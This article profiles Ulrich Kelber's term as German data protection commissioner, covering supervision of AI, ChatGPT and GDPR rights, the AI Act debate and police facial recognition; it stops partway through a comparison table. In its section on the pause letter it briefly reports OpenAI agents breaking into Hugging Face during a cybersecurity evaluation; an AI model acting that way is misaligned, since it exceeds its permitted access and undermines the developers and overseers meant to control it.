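# Ulrich Kelber on ChatGPT, facial recognition and the supervision of AI in Germany

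## Who is Ulrich Kelber, and what power did his office have over AI?

Ulrich Kelber is a German computer scientist and former Social Democratic member of parliament who served as Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information from January 2019 until 2024. The title, abbreviated BfDI in German, refers to both the commissioner and the office in Bonn that the commissioner heads. The commissioner's main task is to check that federal authorities and certain companies obey data protection law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the processing of personal data since 2018. During his term, Kelber took public positions on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a long dispute over police use of facial recognition, and the negotiation of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

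Kelber, born in 1968, studied computer science and biology at the University of Bonn and worked in IT until 2002. He told a symposium in Berlin that he had started his career in a research area devoted to AI (Kelber 2019, *Chancen und Risiken für den datenschutzgerechten Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*). He entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in September 2000 and won the Bonn seat at every election from 2002 to 2017. He worked there on consumer protection, among other fields, and from 2014 to 2018 he was parliamentary state secretary, roughly a junior minister, at the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. He gave up his seat to become commissioner on 7 January 2019.

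### What the commissioner could and could not do

The Bundestag elects the commissioner, but neither parliament nor government can give the commissioner orders. Since 2016 the office has not been part of any ministry. It supervises federal ministries and agencies, including the federal police forces and the intelligence services, along with telecommunications and postal firms. Since May 2018 it has also supervised the tax work of all German tax offices, although the states run them.

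The commissioner can enforce the GDPR with increasingly severe measures. He can warn a body that a planned use of data would probably be unlawful, reprimand it for past violations, order it to change or stop the processing, and fine companies up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the BfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2019 zum Datenschutz* (2020), the office's annual activity report, Kelber wrote that advice always came first and that fines were the exception, though in 2019 he had to impose the first larger ones.

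The commissioner has fewer powers where the state itself holds the most sensitive data. The GDPR does not cover the intelligence services, so he relies on an older German instrument, the formal objection (*Beanstandung*). He tells the responsible ministry that its agency has broken the law, and the ministry has to answer but does not have to comply. Kelber asked lawmakers for powers to impose sanctions on the services, but reported that they had done nothing. For the Federal Police, he wanted at least the corrective powers he already had over the Federal Criminal Police Office. The government's draft would have let him issue an order only after a formal objection, and it lacked an express power to order the deletion of data. Lawmakers also dropped a clear rule they had planned on fines for statutory health insurers, even though these insurers advertise and compete much as private companies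 do.

Most private companies, including most that build or sell AI, are outside the office's jurisdiction. They normally answer to the data protection authority of the German state where they have their seat. The translation company DeepL, for instance, has its head office in Cologne and so answers to the authority of North Rhine-Westphalia. Kelber could tell a federal agency to stop using an AI system, but he usually could not tell the system's maker to stop offering it. Much of what he said about commercial AI was advice or argument, although his title made it sound more binding than it was.

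Kelber could extend his influence beyond his own office in two ways. The first was the Data Protection Conference (DSK), which brings together the federal commissioner and the state authorities, eighteen authorities in all. Working groups, some chaired by the federal commissioner, prepare drafts, and the conference adopts resolutions and decisions so that companies in Hamburg and Munich get the same interpretation of the law. In 2019 it adopted nine resolutions and eleven decisions. During Kelber's term no statute made them binding on companies or on the members themselves, but they carry weight because each authority that agrees to them can act on them.

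The other was the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the heads of the EU's national authorities. It issues guidelines on the GDPR and can take binding decisions when national authorities disagree over a cross-border case. As federal commissioner, Kelber held the German seat on behalf of all the German authorities, including those of the states. But the EDPB does not normally open cases itself. When a company has its European headquarters in an EU country, that country's authority leads, and for the large American internet companies this has nearly always meant Ireland or Luxembourg. In its 2019 activity report, Kelber's office complained that in twenty months neither the Irish nor the Luxembourg authority had settled the central points of a single cross-border complaint, which he called "more than annoying".

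Kelber was more optimistic by the GDPR's fifth anniversary. According to the BfDI (2023), recent decisions had shown him that even the major international providers had to obey the law. He still wanted faster proceedings. He also wanted producers to be liable for data protection, which is a consumer politician's argument for placing the duty on the party that can fix the fault. At present the duty falls on whoever uses the software, even a small business that cannot inspect a product from Microsoft or Google. Kelber thought this unacceptable, especially as AI spread.

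### The principles behind his arguments

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data. Kelber's later arguments about AI draw on six of the GDPR's ideas.

- Legal basis: nobody may process personal data without one of the grounds that the law lists, such as consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the person concerned.
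- Purpose limitation: a controller must fix the purpose when collecting data and may not later use the data for something incompatible with it.
- Data minimisation: a controller may process only as much personal data as the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: personal data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- Transparency: people must be able to find out, in terms they can understand, who is doing what with their data.
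- Data subject rights: a person can demand to see the data about them, have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, have the data erased.

Kelber put transparency before the individual rights to access, correction and erasure. In *Alle meine Daten*, Kelber (2019) explained to an audience near Bonn that people can exercise these rights only if they know who has their data.

German business has long disliked the rule on legal basis. At Kelber's own symposium in September 2019, Iris Plöger of the Federation of German Industries argued that a general ban with exceptions was outdated in the age of AI and no longer tenable, in a talk his office published (BfDI, 2019). Kelber addressed this kind of criticism in his opening speech. He said companies liked to call data the new oil and accuse the authorities of making it scarce, but that personal data are worth money because they concern individuals,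 and need protection for the same reason.

### The Hambach Declaration

The German authorities first set out together what these principles mean for AI on 3 April 2019, three months after Kelber took office. They met at Hambach Castle because a crowd had gathered there in 1832 to demand freedom and democracy, according to the DSK's press release, *Datenschützer beschließen Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019). Dieter Kugelmann, the commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, chaired the meeting. The declaration is the joint position of eighteen authorities, including Kelber's.

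The DSK's *Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019) contains seven requirements. The authorities derived them from rules already in force, mostly the GDPR, and expected developers and users of AI to comply at once.

*AI must not turn people into objects.* This principle rests on the guarantee of human dignity in the German constitution and on Article 22 of the GDPR, which, with limited exceptions, prohibits leaving decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person to a machine alone. A bank that lets software refuse loans would need an employee who can review a case and overturn the result, and it would have to hear the customer's side. An employee who approves every result without reviewing it would hardly be enough.

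*AI may serve only constitutionally legitimate purposes, and purpose limitation still holds.* The authorities expressly applied this to training data. A hospital that has collected scans to treat patients must check whether training a model is compatible with that purpose before it gives the scans to a developer.

*AI must be transparent, traceable and explainable.* The DSK wants operators to explain a system's results and to open the process behind them to scrutiny, along with information about the training data where appropriate. The operator of a credit-scoring system would have to tell applicants which facts counted and how the system combined them.

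*AI must avoid discrimination.* The authorities had in mind a company that trained a system on its successful past applicants, most of them men. The system then marked women down, even though its data didn't include anyone's sex. Operators must therefore check for hidden discrimination before putting a system into use, aiming to exclude it reliably, and keep monitoring afterwards.

Data minimisation requires developers to ask whether anonymous data would be enough, and sometimes it is. At the symposium, Jürgen Bönninger of the vehicle-data company FSD described software that detects defective shock absorbers with high accuracy and needs no personal data. The BfDI noted that the manufacturers often sent personal data anyway, which FSD then had to remove.

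*AI needs someone responsible.* The parties involved must decide and state which of them is the controller. The controller is responsible for people's rights and for security, including protection against outsiders who manipulate the system's results. Before processing starts, it will usually also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people.

*AI needs technical and organisational standards.* The authorities acknowledged that no specific standards for AI and data protection existed. They also said that people do not become pseudonymous merely because they seem to disappear in a large mass of data. In November 2019 the DSK's *Empfehlungen für eine datenschutzkonforme Gestaltung von KI-Systemen* (2019) recommended measures for each phase of an AI system's life.

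### What Kelber said about it, and where he had doubts

Kelber backed the declaration from the start. In a statement available in English in *Hambach Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the consultancy Aphaia, he called it a clear signal and said that human dignity "must remain the yardstick of our actions". Alongside dignity he named informational self-determination, the right under German constitutional law to decide what happens to one's own data. In his activity report he went further than the declaration and advised parliament to write a "principle of explainability" into law. This advice suggests that he thought the GDPR's existing duty was too weak, or at least too vague, to rely on.

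In *Der Einzug der Künstlichen Intelligenz in die Rechtspflege*, a speech to lawyers in Saarbrücken on 19 September 2019, Kelber (2019) said that AI was becoming the litmus test for data protection. The authorities had to help shape the technology from the beginning instead of lamenting the damage later, he said, and he described this as the whole point of the Hambach Declaration. But he also said it would be extremely difficult to check a "black box" system for transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation. For an impact assessment, the law requires the controller to estimate in advance what will happen to personal data. Kelber said this was "more or less completely impossible" with a self-learning system, whose own developers cannot follow every step.

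This fits poorly with the DSK's declaration five months earlier, which said that AI systems would usually need such an assessment. Kelber expected changes to the law, and expected supervisors and courts to make the GDPR's open wording more precise, but he did not conclude that the duty should be dropped. According to the BfDI, five days later in Berlin he again conceded that self-learning systems are often black boxes, and called it "fundamentally wrong" to think that AI and data protection exclude each other. Both can be true, but in 2019 he had more of a general plan for reconciling them than a specific method.

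Part of the programme came from the Data Ethics Commission, a panel of sixteen experts who advised the federal government. Kelber joined it when he became commissioner. The BfDI's *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019) set out the panel's proposal to regulate algorithms according to the harm they could do. In his talk near Bonn, Kelber went through the five levels. Most algorithms, such as the software in a drinks machine, would need no special rules. Personalised prices might need approval in advance. Credit ratings by companies with great market power could be monitored continuously by officials through a live interface, and weapons that use algorithms to decide whom to kill would be banned. The panel wanted an EU regulation based on this scheme. About five years later, the EU adopted the AI Act, which also sets duties according to risk.

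The authorities' examples at Hambach were tumour detection, voice assistants and the sorting of job applications, all systems with a fairly definite task. They were not thinking of chatbots, and ChatGPT was still three and a half years away. The kind of model behind ChatGPT learns from text gathered across the web, which is full of names, life stories and quarrels. Some of the seven requirements are fairly easy to apply to such a model. For example, the rule that a human must take serious decisions concerns how people use a model, whatever it learned from. The three principles that Kelber had singled out in Saarbrücken are much harder to apply.

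Training a commercial model on a 2012 forum post about someone's illness raises a problem of purpose limitation, because the person did not write the post for that purpose. A developer can answer that copying the page is a new collection of data, with training as its original purpose. That may avoid the question of compatibility, but the developer then needs a separate legal basis for the collection, and "a model that can be used for almost anything" is a vague description of a purpose. Minimisation is also hard to apply, because nearly any text might be useful for such a general purpose. Using anonymous data to avoid these problems is harder than it was for shock absorbers, since nobody can reliably remove every trace of identifiable people from billions of pages. Transparency is difficult too, because most of the people in the text do not know they are in it and so cannot ask for access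 or erasure.

None of the declaration's seven headings is devoted to accuracy. The authorities covered it only through a general reference to the GDPR's principles, which was reasonable enough for systems that sort X-rays or applications. But a chatbot can produce a fluent, false account of a living person, and the declaration offered little specific guidance on that problem when Kelber spoke about ChatGPT in 2023.

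## What did Kelber say about ChatGPT, and could Germany have banned it?

On 30 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the chatbot's American developer, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there the next day. The authority's inquiry followed a security breach earlier that month. VOA reported that the data exposed over nine hours included names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, and that some users saw parts of other people's conversations.

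The order went well beyond the breach. In *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the authority objected that OpenAI collected personal data unlawfully, did not inform the people concerned and had no age check to keep children out, and that ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes false. The German lawyer Niko Härting (2023), in *Tutti Frutti guaranteed*, counted four very different grounds and wrote that no German data protection official would have dared to issue such an order.

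The following Monday the business newspaper Handelsblatt published a comment from Kelber's side. VOA's English version read, "In principle, such action is also possible in Germany", and added that it would be a matter for the states. Germany had asked Italy for more information but had not announced a ban. Some editors made this sound like a threat. iTnews Asia's *Germany could block ChatGPT if needed, says data protection chief* has nearly the same text as VOA's report, but the words "if needed" appear only in the headline.

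The sentence was the position of Kelber's office, but reports also differ on who said it. VOA and iTnews Asia attribute it to Kelber, while a report copied by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles, attributes it to his spokeswoman. The copy is a weak source, but the spokeswoman is perhaps more likely to have said it, since journalists often shorten "a spokeswoman for the commissioner" to the commissioner's name and seldom do the reverse.

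### Who could have issued a ban

The statement was legally correct. In spring 2023 OpenAI had no office in the EU, so Ireland's data protection authority was not its lead supervisor, and any national authority could order the company to stop processing data. In Germany the states held this power, as Thuringia's authority pointed out in a press release on 14 April, TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023).

The federal government took the same view in June, when members of the far-right party AfD asked whether it planned to block ChatGPT. The government replied in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (Bundesregierung, 2023) that the decision belonged to the independent data protection authorities. So Germany could have banned ChatGPT, but neither Kelber nor the federal government had the power to do it.

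Kelber did supervise federal bodies, and several of them were already experimenting with such systems. According to the same reply, the Foreign Office was testing Dolly 2.0, an openly available language model, and the defence ministry had spent about 380,000 euros on studies by its IT company.

The state authorities started to investigate. Dieter Kugelmann of Rhineland-Palatinate, who had chaired the Hambach meeting, told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that they were considering a ban. The IAPP reported that he insisted a developer needs a legal basis even when it uses personal data only for training. Marit Hansen, the commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out a data protection impact assessment, according to CryptoSlate's *German state regulators begin privacy inquiry into ChatGPT*. In 2019, Kelber had called such an assessment almost impossible to produce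 for a self-learning system.

No German authority blocked ChatGPT. In Italy it was back online by 29 April, after OpenAI had changed the age check for new users, as the AfD members noted in the preface to their questions. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force to help the national authorities coordinate their inquiries. OpenAI established a European base in Dublin before the task force published its first findings in May 2024. From then on the Irish authority led on new cases, and other national authorities could largely no longer act directly against OpenAI as Italy's had. The Italian authority still finished its own case about OpenAI's earlier conduct and fined the company 15 million euros in December 2024. OpenAI announced an appeal.

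Germany had a similar case in 2025 with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU office. Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal and left it to them to remove it from their stores. BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, calls this a "requested" blocking. The case suggests that a state authority can act against a foreign chatbot, though an order that the company ignores may be less effective than an app store's cooperation.

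### The written statement of May 2023

Kelber explained his position a few weeks after the Italian order, when the Bundestag's digital committee sent its experts eighteen questions about generative AI. In the BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), dated 22 May, he declined to answer seven of them, including those on industrial policy and the next stages of AI, because they were outside his responsibility.

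Kelber started from the position that data protection law applies as soon as anyone processes personal data to develop, train or use an AI system. This applies to both finished applications and foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build applications. The law therefore covers training, even if the public has not yet used the product.

He did think that the AI Act, then still under negotiation, should treat foundation models separately. Data protection law already distinguishes the controller from a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf, so that each has duties it can fulfil. Kelber wanted duties divided in a similar way among the companies in the AI supply chain, without gaps.

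Kelber thought developers should disclose which sources they had trained on and how they had filtered them, and not only for privacy reasons. A model's "world view" depends heavily on its training data, he wrote, so choosing the data implicitly moderates its answers. He mentioned sexuality, violence and the understanding of history as subjects on which even free societies differ. A public body can judge whether a model is suitable for its use only if it knows which data the developer used and left out.

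Kelber also argued that developers of foundation models should have clearly defined responsibilities, backed by sanctions. His main concern was protecting a person's rights when several companies stand between that person and the model. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model, for example, the customer knows only the bank. Kelber argued that the company the customer deals with must be able to put the customer's rights into effect, so the developer must build and document a process for doing this. Otherwise, people might have to send their complaints and requests to every present and future operator of the model.

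Kelber was stricter about children's data. He said it should in principle stay out of generative AI, because children often do not understand the risks and cannot effectively use their rights. He suggested that developers could filter the training data, and said they should credibly show how they had made sure that the model contained no data about minors. He did not say how to recognise such data, which is a real gap because a forum post seldom states its author's age.

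He still rejected requiring users to identify themselves, even to protect children, because it would make anonymous use practically impossible. He preferred limits built into the system, like search engines' safe-search settings, along with education at home and at school. One of the Italian authority's main complaints had been that ChatGPT had no age check. The two positions are compatible if a company can check users' ages without learning their identities, but Kelber did not say how.

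Kelber also saw technical problems with watermarks. Watermarking AI-generated images requires the provider's cooperation, and he expected freely available models to be powerful enough for people to avoid providers that cooperate. Genuine photographs could be marked instead, but if each camera signs its pictures, every photo can be traced to the camera's owner, which could endanger whistleblowers and dissidents. If all cameras from one manufacturer share a key, someone may extract it and use it to certify fakes. Detection software, he wrote, constantly has to keep up with the generators, and propaganda can do its damage before anyone identifies it. He supported a simple duty to label media made mainly by AI, because it would cover the many cases in which nobody intends to deceive.

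### The CV that ChatGPT invented

Two days later Kelber joined the committee's hearing by video and had three minutes to speak. He gave what he called a narcissistic example, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023). He had asked ChatGPT for his own CV, and it invented and embellished almost everything except his current post. It described him as a lawyer who had been an assistant to a professor, when he was a computer scientist who had worked at an AI research institution.

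Kelber called this laughable in his own case, but asked what would happen if someone applying for a flat, a job or insurance had the same problem. He expected that data protection law and the AI Act would not be enough, and that lawmakers would have to address such cases in the laws for each field.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of a word. During training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that these predictions match the training text better. Many German politicians are lawyers, and Kelber had been a state secretary at the justice ministry, so a law degree was probably a plausible continuation. The model has no entry for "Kelber, Ulrich" with a field for his profession, which makes each of his rights harder to apply than with an ordinary database.

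*Access.* OpenAI would have to tell Kelber which data about him it processes and where they came from. If it has kept its training text, it could search for his name, but the search would also find other people called Kelber and miss passages that describe him without naming him. It might turn up a dozen accurate biographies and no mention of the law degree, because the model generated that detail itself. OpenAI also can't list everything the model might say about him, since the answer can change with the wording of the question, and even when the same question is repeated.

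In a database, a clerk can correct Kelber's profession by replacing "lawyer" with "computer scientist". The developer of a language model can train it further on correct text, but this does not guarantee the right answer to every question and may change answers about other people. The developer can also let the chatbot look up a reliable source before answering, which helps if the chatbot uses the source properly. Another option is to block all answers about Kelber, but this removes true statements as well as false ones. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct just the date.

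Erasing a page from the training data affects only models trained afterwards. To be certain of removing its influence from an existing model, the developer would have to retrain the model without the page, which is too expensive to do for each request. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, but it is difficult to prove that no influence remains. In Kelber's case there may be no page to delete. He was also a public official, and the right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression and information.

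The federal government assured the AfD members that people could use all three rights against false statements by ChatGPT, but did not explain how. The European task force went further in May 2024. It found that a warning about unreliable answers is useful but does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle, and that a company cannot excuse a violation by calling compliance technically impossible. These findings support Kelber's demand that developers build the necessary processes, but they include no method for correcting a single fact.

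### His answer to the pause letter

The committee had also asked about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023, the letter's signatories called on AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They warned of a race to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

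In his written statement, Kelber supported much of the letter. He wanted strong regulation, competent authorities, transparency, labelling and responsibility for damage caused by AI. He also agreed that society should not leave the debate to technology entrepreneurs who lack democratic legitimacy. He disliked the idea that society must "adapt" to AI, because he thought people should develop AI for the common good instead. He doubted that the pause would achieve much unless the work done in those months was coordinated overall. This was a fair practical objection, although the signatories had asked laboratories and outside experts to use the time to develop shared safety rules.

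He did not share the fear about control, writing that AI systems are "sehr wohl kontrollierbar" (roughly, "can indeed be controlled") with suitable regulation and supervision.

But the signatories were worried about technical control, meaning whether a developer can make a system reliably do what it should and stop it when it does not. Kelber answered with institutional control, meaning whether the state can make the developer follow rules. A regulator can make up for a technical weakness by forbidding the release of a system that its makers cannot control, but only if someone notices the weakness in time and the system stays where its makers put it. Kelber himself said in 2019 that the developers of self-learning systems cannot follow every step, which should have made him more cautious here.

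The difference showed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Authorities can punish such a failure and demand stronger safeguards, but only after the agents have acted. On the narrower question of whether developers could reliably control their systems, the signatories' worry has held up better than Kelber's confidence.

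### Innovation and the cost for small firms

Several experts at the hearing feared that regulation would push Europe out of the market. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, said that every additional requirement took up creative energy that small firms could not spare. He compared the draft AI Act to holding computer manufacturers responsible for nasty letters people write on their machines. As the maker of a foundation model, he said, he could neither foresee nor control what his customers did with it.

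Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, worried that strict rules would bring fixed costs that Google and Microsoft could easily afford but smaller European companies could not, which might leave the market to those two. He also pointed out that Google's chatbot Bard was then available in 180 countries but not in the EU. He wanted minimum standards for foundation models, with most of the detailed rules applying to risky applications, such as medicine.

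Rasmus Rothe of the German AI association said that founders and investors were already leaving because of the uncertainty. The worry about the cost of compliance was reasonable, but when a member asked Rothe for a figure, he could not give one because the drafts kept changing. Nobody else at the hearing gave a figure either.

Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, was unimpressed by claims that some requirements were technically impossible. She said that if nobody could build a car with brakes, people would give up the car rather than the brakes.

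Kelber spoke after all of them and agreed that the law must make innovation possible. He named certification and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a product under an authority's supervision. Referring to the AI Act's pyramid of risk levels, he said authorities should look closely at the top, and the many applications at the base should face no barriers to market entry. He also wanted clear liability, unlike in data protection law, where he said "everything" ends up with the last party in the chain.

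This is a good answer for a small company that uses AI for a harmless purpose. Such a company would have few duties under the AI Act, and Kelber's liability rule would move some of its burden to the company that built the model. It is a weaker answer to Andrulis, whose small company built models and would have had to disclose sources, filter out children's data and run a process for everyone to exercise their rights. The GDPR also has no equivalent to the base of the pyramid. It adjusts some duties to the risk, but even a harmless application needs a legal basis for processing personal data.

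No committee member asked Kelber anything in the two rounds of questions. The members came closest to the problem of finished models at the very end, when Petra Sitte of the Left party asked about copyright. She wanted to know what to do about models that developers had trained before authors had a standard way to object. Hacker said that this was very complicated, and the chair closed the hearing.

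### Do language models contain personal data?

In the BfDI's *32. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, his activity report for 2023, Kelber wrote that data protection had to cover the whole life of an AI system. He also reported that a task force of the German authorities was working on generative AI. But the authorities soon disagreed on a basic point.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority published the thesis that a large language model stores no personal data, because it contains fragments of words and mathematical relations between them, and no longer any information that refers to a particular person. Under this thesis, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, and nobody could demand that the model itself be corrected or erased. People would keep their rights over what users type in and what the chatbot puts out. The authority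 accepted Kelber's starting point that the GDPR applies to training with personal data.

The obvious objection is that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word. If a question can make a model output someone's address, it seems odd to say that the model did not contain it. Hamburg could reply that one extraction does not turn every parameter into personal data, but that would do little to help the person whose address was revealed.

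The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if anyone using all the means reasonably likely to be used would be very unlikely to extract personal data from it or obtain them through questions. The board also found that unlawful training can affect the lawfulness of later use, and that a company adopting someone else's model should make appropriate checks. This fits Kelber's view that responsibility begins with the developer, but it leaves some of the burden on the small users he wanted to relieve.

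Developers have done better on the legal basis. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a consumer organisation's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a summary examination, the court found that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest and did not need consent. Users could object, and Meta said it would leave out minors' accounts. That partly meets Kelber's demand about children, although an adult's public post can easily be about a child. In November 2025 a Munich court held, in a copyright case against OpenAI, that song lyrics a model can reproduce are contained in its parameters. The ruling does not interpret the GDPR, but it makes Hamburg's view that models do not store content harder to defend.

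Kelber's old office returned to the question in the summer of 2025 with a public consultation on personal data in AI models, which covered memorised training data and how people can exercise their rights, among other topics. That November, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI. This would make training easier to justify, but it would also confirm what Kelber had told the Bundestag, that training needs a justification. It would not give someone in his position a practical way to correct a false claim that he had a law degree.

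## Why did Kelber oppose facial recognition in public and police data analysis?

Kelber could do more about police surveillance than about ChatGPT, because his office supervised the federal police forces. The Federal Police guard Germany's railway stations and airports, and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) runs the national police databases. In 2019 his office published a press release whose title urged restraint on facial recognition, according to a footnote in the scholarly chapter *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*. In January 2020 the interior ministry's draft of a new Federal Police Act would have allowed automatic facial recognition at 135 stations and 14 airports, but the minister, Horst Seehofer, removed the clause within weeks.

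On 5 June 2024, near the end of his term, Kelber said that using facial recognition in public spaces posed particularly high risks to people's freedoms and rights (BfDI, *Berlin Group adopts working paper on facial recognition technology*, 2024). He mentioned passport checks at airports as an example of the technology's spread. He did not reject it everywhere, and said people could ultimately benefit from it if its limits were clear. His office chaired the "Berlin Group", in which data protection authorities, researchers and other organisations from around the world discuss technology. With his support, the group rejected systems that claim to detect emotions or character from a face, because they are inaccurate and very likely to discriminate.

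### What happens when a camera scans a crowd

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. It then compares the template with others and calculates a similarity score for each. If a score is above a threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match. With a lower threshold, the police find more of the people they want but also stop more people by mistake.

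Facial recognition software at a passport gate compares one traveller with the photo in their passport, whereas on a station concourse it compares everyone who walks past with a list of wanted people. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) points out that people usually do not know about the second kind of search, which can run live or on stored recordings.

A template is also harder to replace than other data. People can replace a stolen password or credit card number, but not their face, Simone Ruf (2024) told the Bundestag in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*. Ruf works for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that brings strategic lawsuits. Every new collection of face data therefore adds a risk that may last for decades. Kelber objected to one such collection in his last days in office, when the government wanted to let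 airlines and airport operators read the chips in passports. According to heise online's *Criticism from Kelber*, this would have given private bodies access to official biometric photographs for the first time.

Scanning a crowd also affects people whom nobody suspects. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and ten of them are on the wanted list, the system has to measure the other 99,990 to find the ten. The police can delete their templates within a second, which reduces the harm considerably. But in a 2018 decision that Ruf cites, the Federal Constitutional Court held that such a comparison interferes with a person's rights even without a match. The police therefore need a law that justifies scanning everyone, not just searching for the ten.

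Kelber's office added that repeated recognition can link a person's movements, political views and health over time. Cameras outside clinics or at demonstrations can reveal all three. Ruf argued that people who expect this may stay away from demonstrations even if they have done nothing wrong. This deterrent effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. Ruf gave no figure, and the effect is hard to measure because nobody counts the people who stay at home.

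### False alarms at Berlin Südkreuz

In June 2024 Kelber gave inaccuracy as a reason for rejecting emotion recognition. Other critics have also used this argument against searching for wanted people with facial recognition, usually citing a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. The trial began in August 2017 with about 300 volunteers, whose photos served as the wanted list. In BlnBDI's *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* (2017), Maja Smoltczyk, Berlin's data protection commissioner at the time, warned of an enormous risk of misuse.

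The interior ministry called the trial a success in October 2018. It reported that the systems had recognised about 80% of the volunteers who passed and had raised false alarms for fewer than 0.1% of passers-by. But at a station with 100,000 passengers a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 100 false alarms. If ten wanted people also passed, the system would find eight of them, so officers would get 108 alarms that day, of which only about one in fourteen would be correct.

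This is an upper estimate, since the ministry reported a rate below 0.1%. At a tenth of that rate, there would be ten false alarms and eight correct ones, which a police station could handle. Algorithms have improved a lot since 2018, so false alarms are a weaker argument against the technology than they were. Kelber's main objection would apply even to a system that made no mistakes, because it would still scan everyone and would be better at following people.

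Errors also affect some groups more than others. Ruf wrote that facial recognition misidentifies non-white, non-binary and transgender people particularly often. *Gender Shades*, one of the studies she cites, tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photo, so it is only indirect evidence about matching faces to a list. The American standards institute NIST provided better evidence in 2019, when it found higher false match rates for Black and Asian faces in many algorithms.

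### The case for the technology

Dirk Peglow, chairman of the Association of German Criminal Investigators, has argued that the police depend on modern technology to fight many kinds of crime. In heise online's *Real-time facial recognition*, he says that data protection matters but "must not become the protection of perpetrators". He wants lawmakers to create any powers the police lack as quickly as possible.

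In February 2024, police in Berlin arrested Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for more than thirty years. Some months earlier, a journalist had found photos of her with PimEyes, a search engine for faces. Police representatives asked why officers could not use a tool that any journalist could use.

Such a search works only because a company has already made templates of vast numbers of people without their consent. The best-known is Clearview AI, an American firm that has copied billions of photos from the web and sells searches to police forces. In June 2020 the European Data Protection Board, where Kelber held the German seat, said that police use of Clearview would probably violate EU law. Hamburg's data protection authority took up a complaint from a resident, the computer scientist Matthias Marx, and in 2021 ordered Clearview to delete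 his template, but did not order it to delete anyone else's.

Kelber had a more direct dispute with the BKA, which he supervised. In 2019 the BKA tested how accurately several manufacturers' products recognised faces, using images of about three million people, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance testing data sparks ethics concerns in Germany*. Marx also asked Kelber's office about the test, and the reply, the BfDI's *Datenschutz beim Bundeskriminalamt (BKA)* (2023), describes the products as commercially available systems for use in criminal investigation. According to heise online, the BKA thought the GDPR gave it a sufficient legal basis, but Kelber disagreed. The test probably helped the BKA choose a better product, but people whose photos are in police files did not provide them so that companies' software could be compared.

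Despite the slogan about perpetrators, Kelber and Peglow agreed that the police need legal authority for these methods. Peglow wanted parliament to grant it quickly, while Kelber had for years called for a moratorium on new security laws until independent researchers had examined the existing ones. A moratorium is hard to defend in a case like Klette's, where the benefit is obvious and no existing power would have achieved the same result, but it is a better response to general claims that new powers are useful. Saxony, for instance, authorised biometric recognition in public in 2019 and let the power lapse after its first evaluation, which Ruf attributes to a lack of effectiveness.

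Some authorities used facial recognition before there was a specific law on it. BlnBDI's *Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte stellt Jahresbericht 2024 vor* (2025) says the public learned from the media in spring 2024 that Berlin's prosecutors had used a facial recognition system in several cases. Ruf wrote that investigators relied on a combination of general rules on observation and data matching, none of which mentions facial recognition. heise online's *Data protection amendment* reported that, at the hearing for which she wrote her statement, the idea of a ban had support from the police side as well as from activists.

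### From a proposed ban to the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would limit live facial recognition by the police, with several exceptions. Two months later the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion that went much further. It called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in publicly accessible spaces by face, gait, voice or other features, regardless of who operated the system. Kelber was a member of the board when it adopted the opinion. The German coalition that took office that December, led by his party, also promised to use European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

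The EU did not adopt the ban. The table compares the opinion with the AI Act as the EU passed it in 2024.

| Practice | Joint opinion of 2021 | AI Act |
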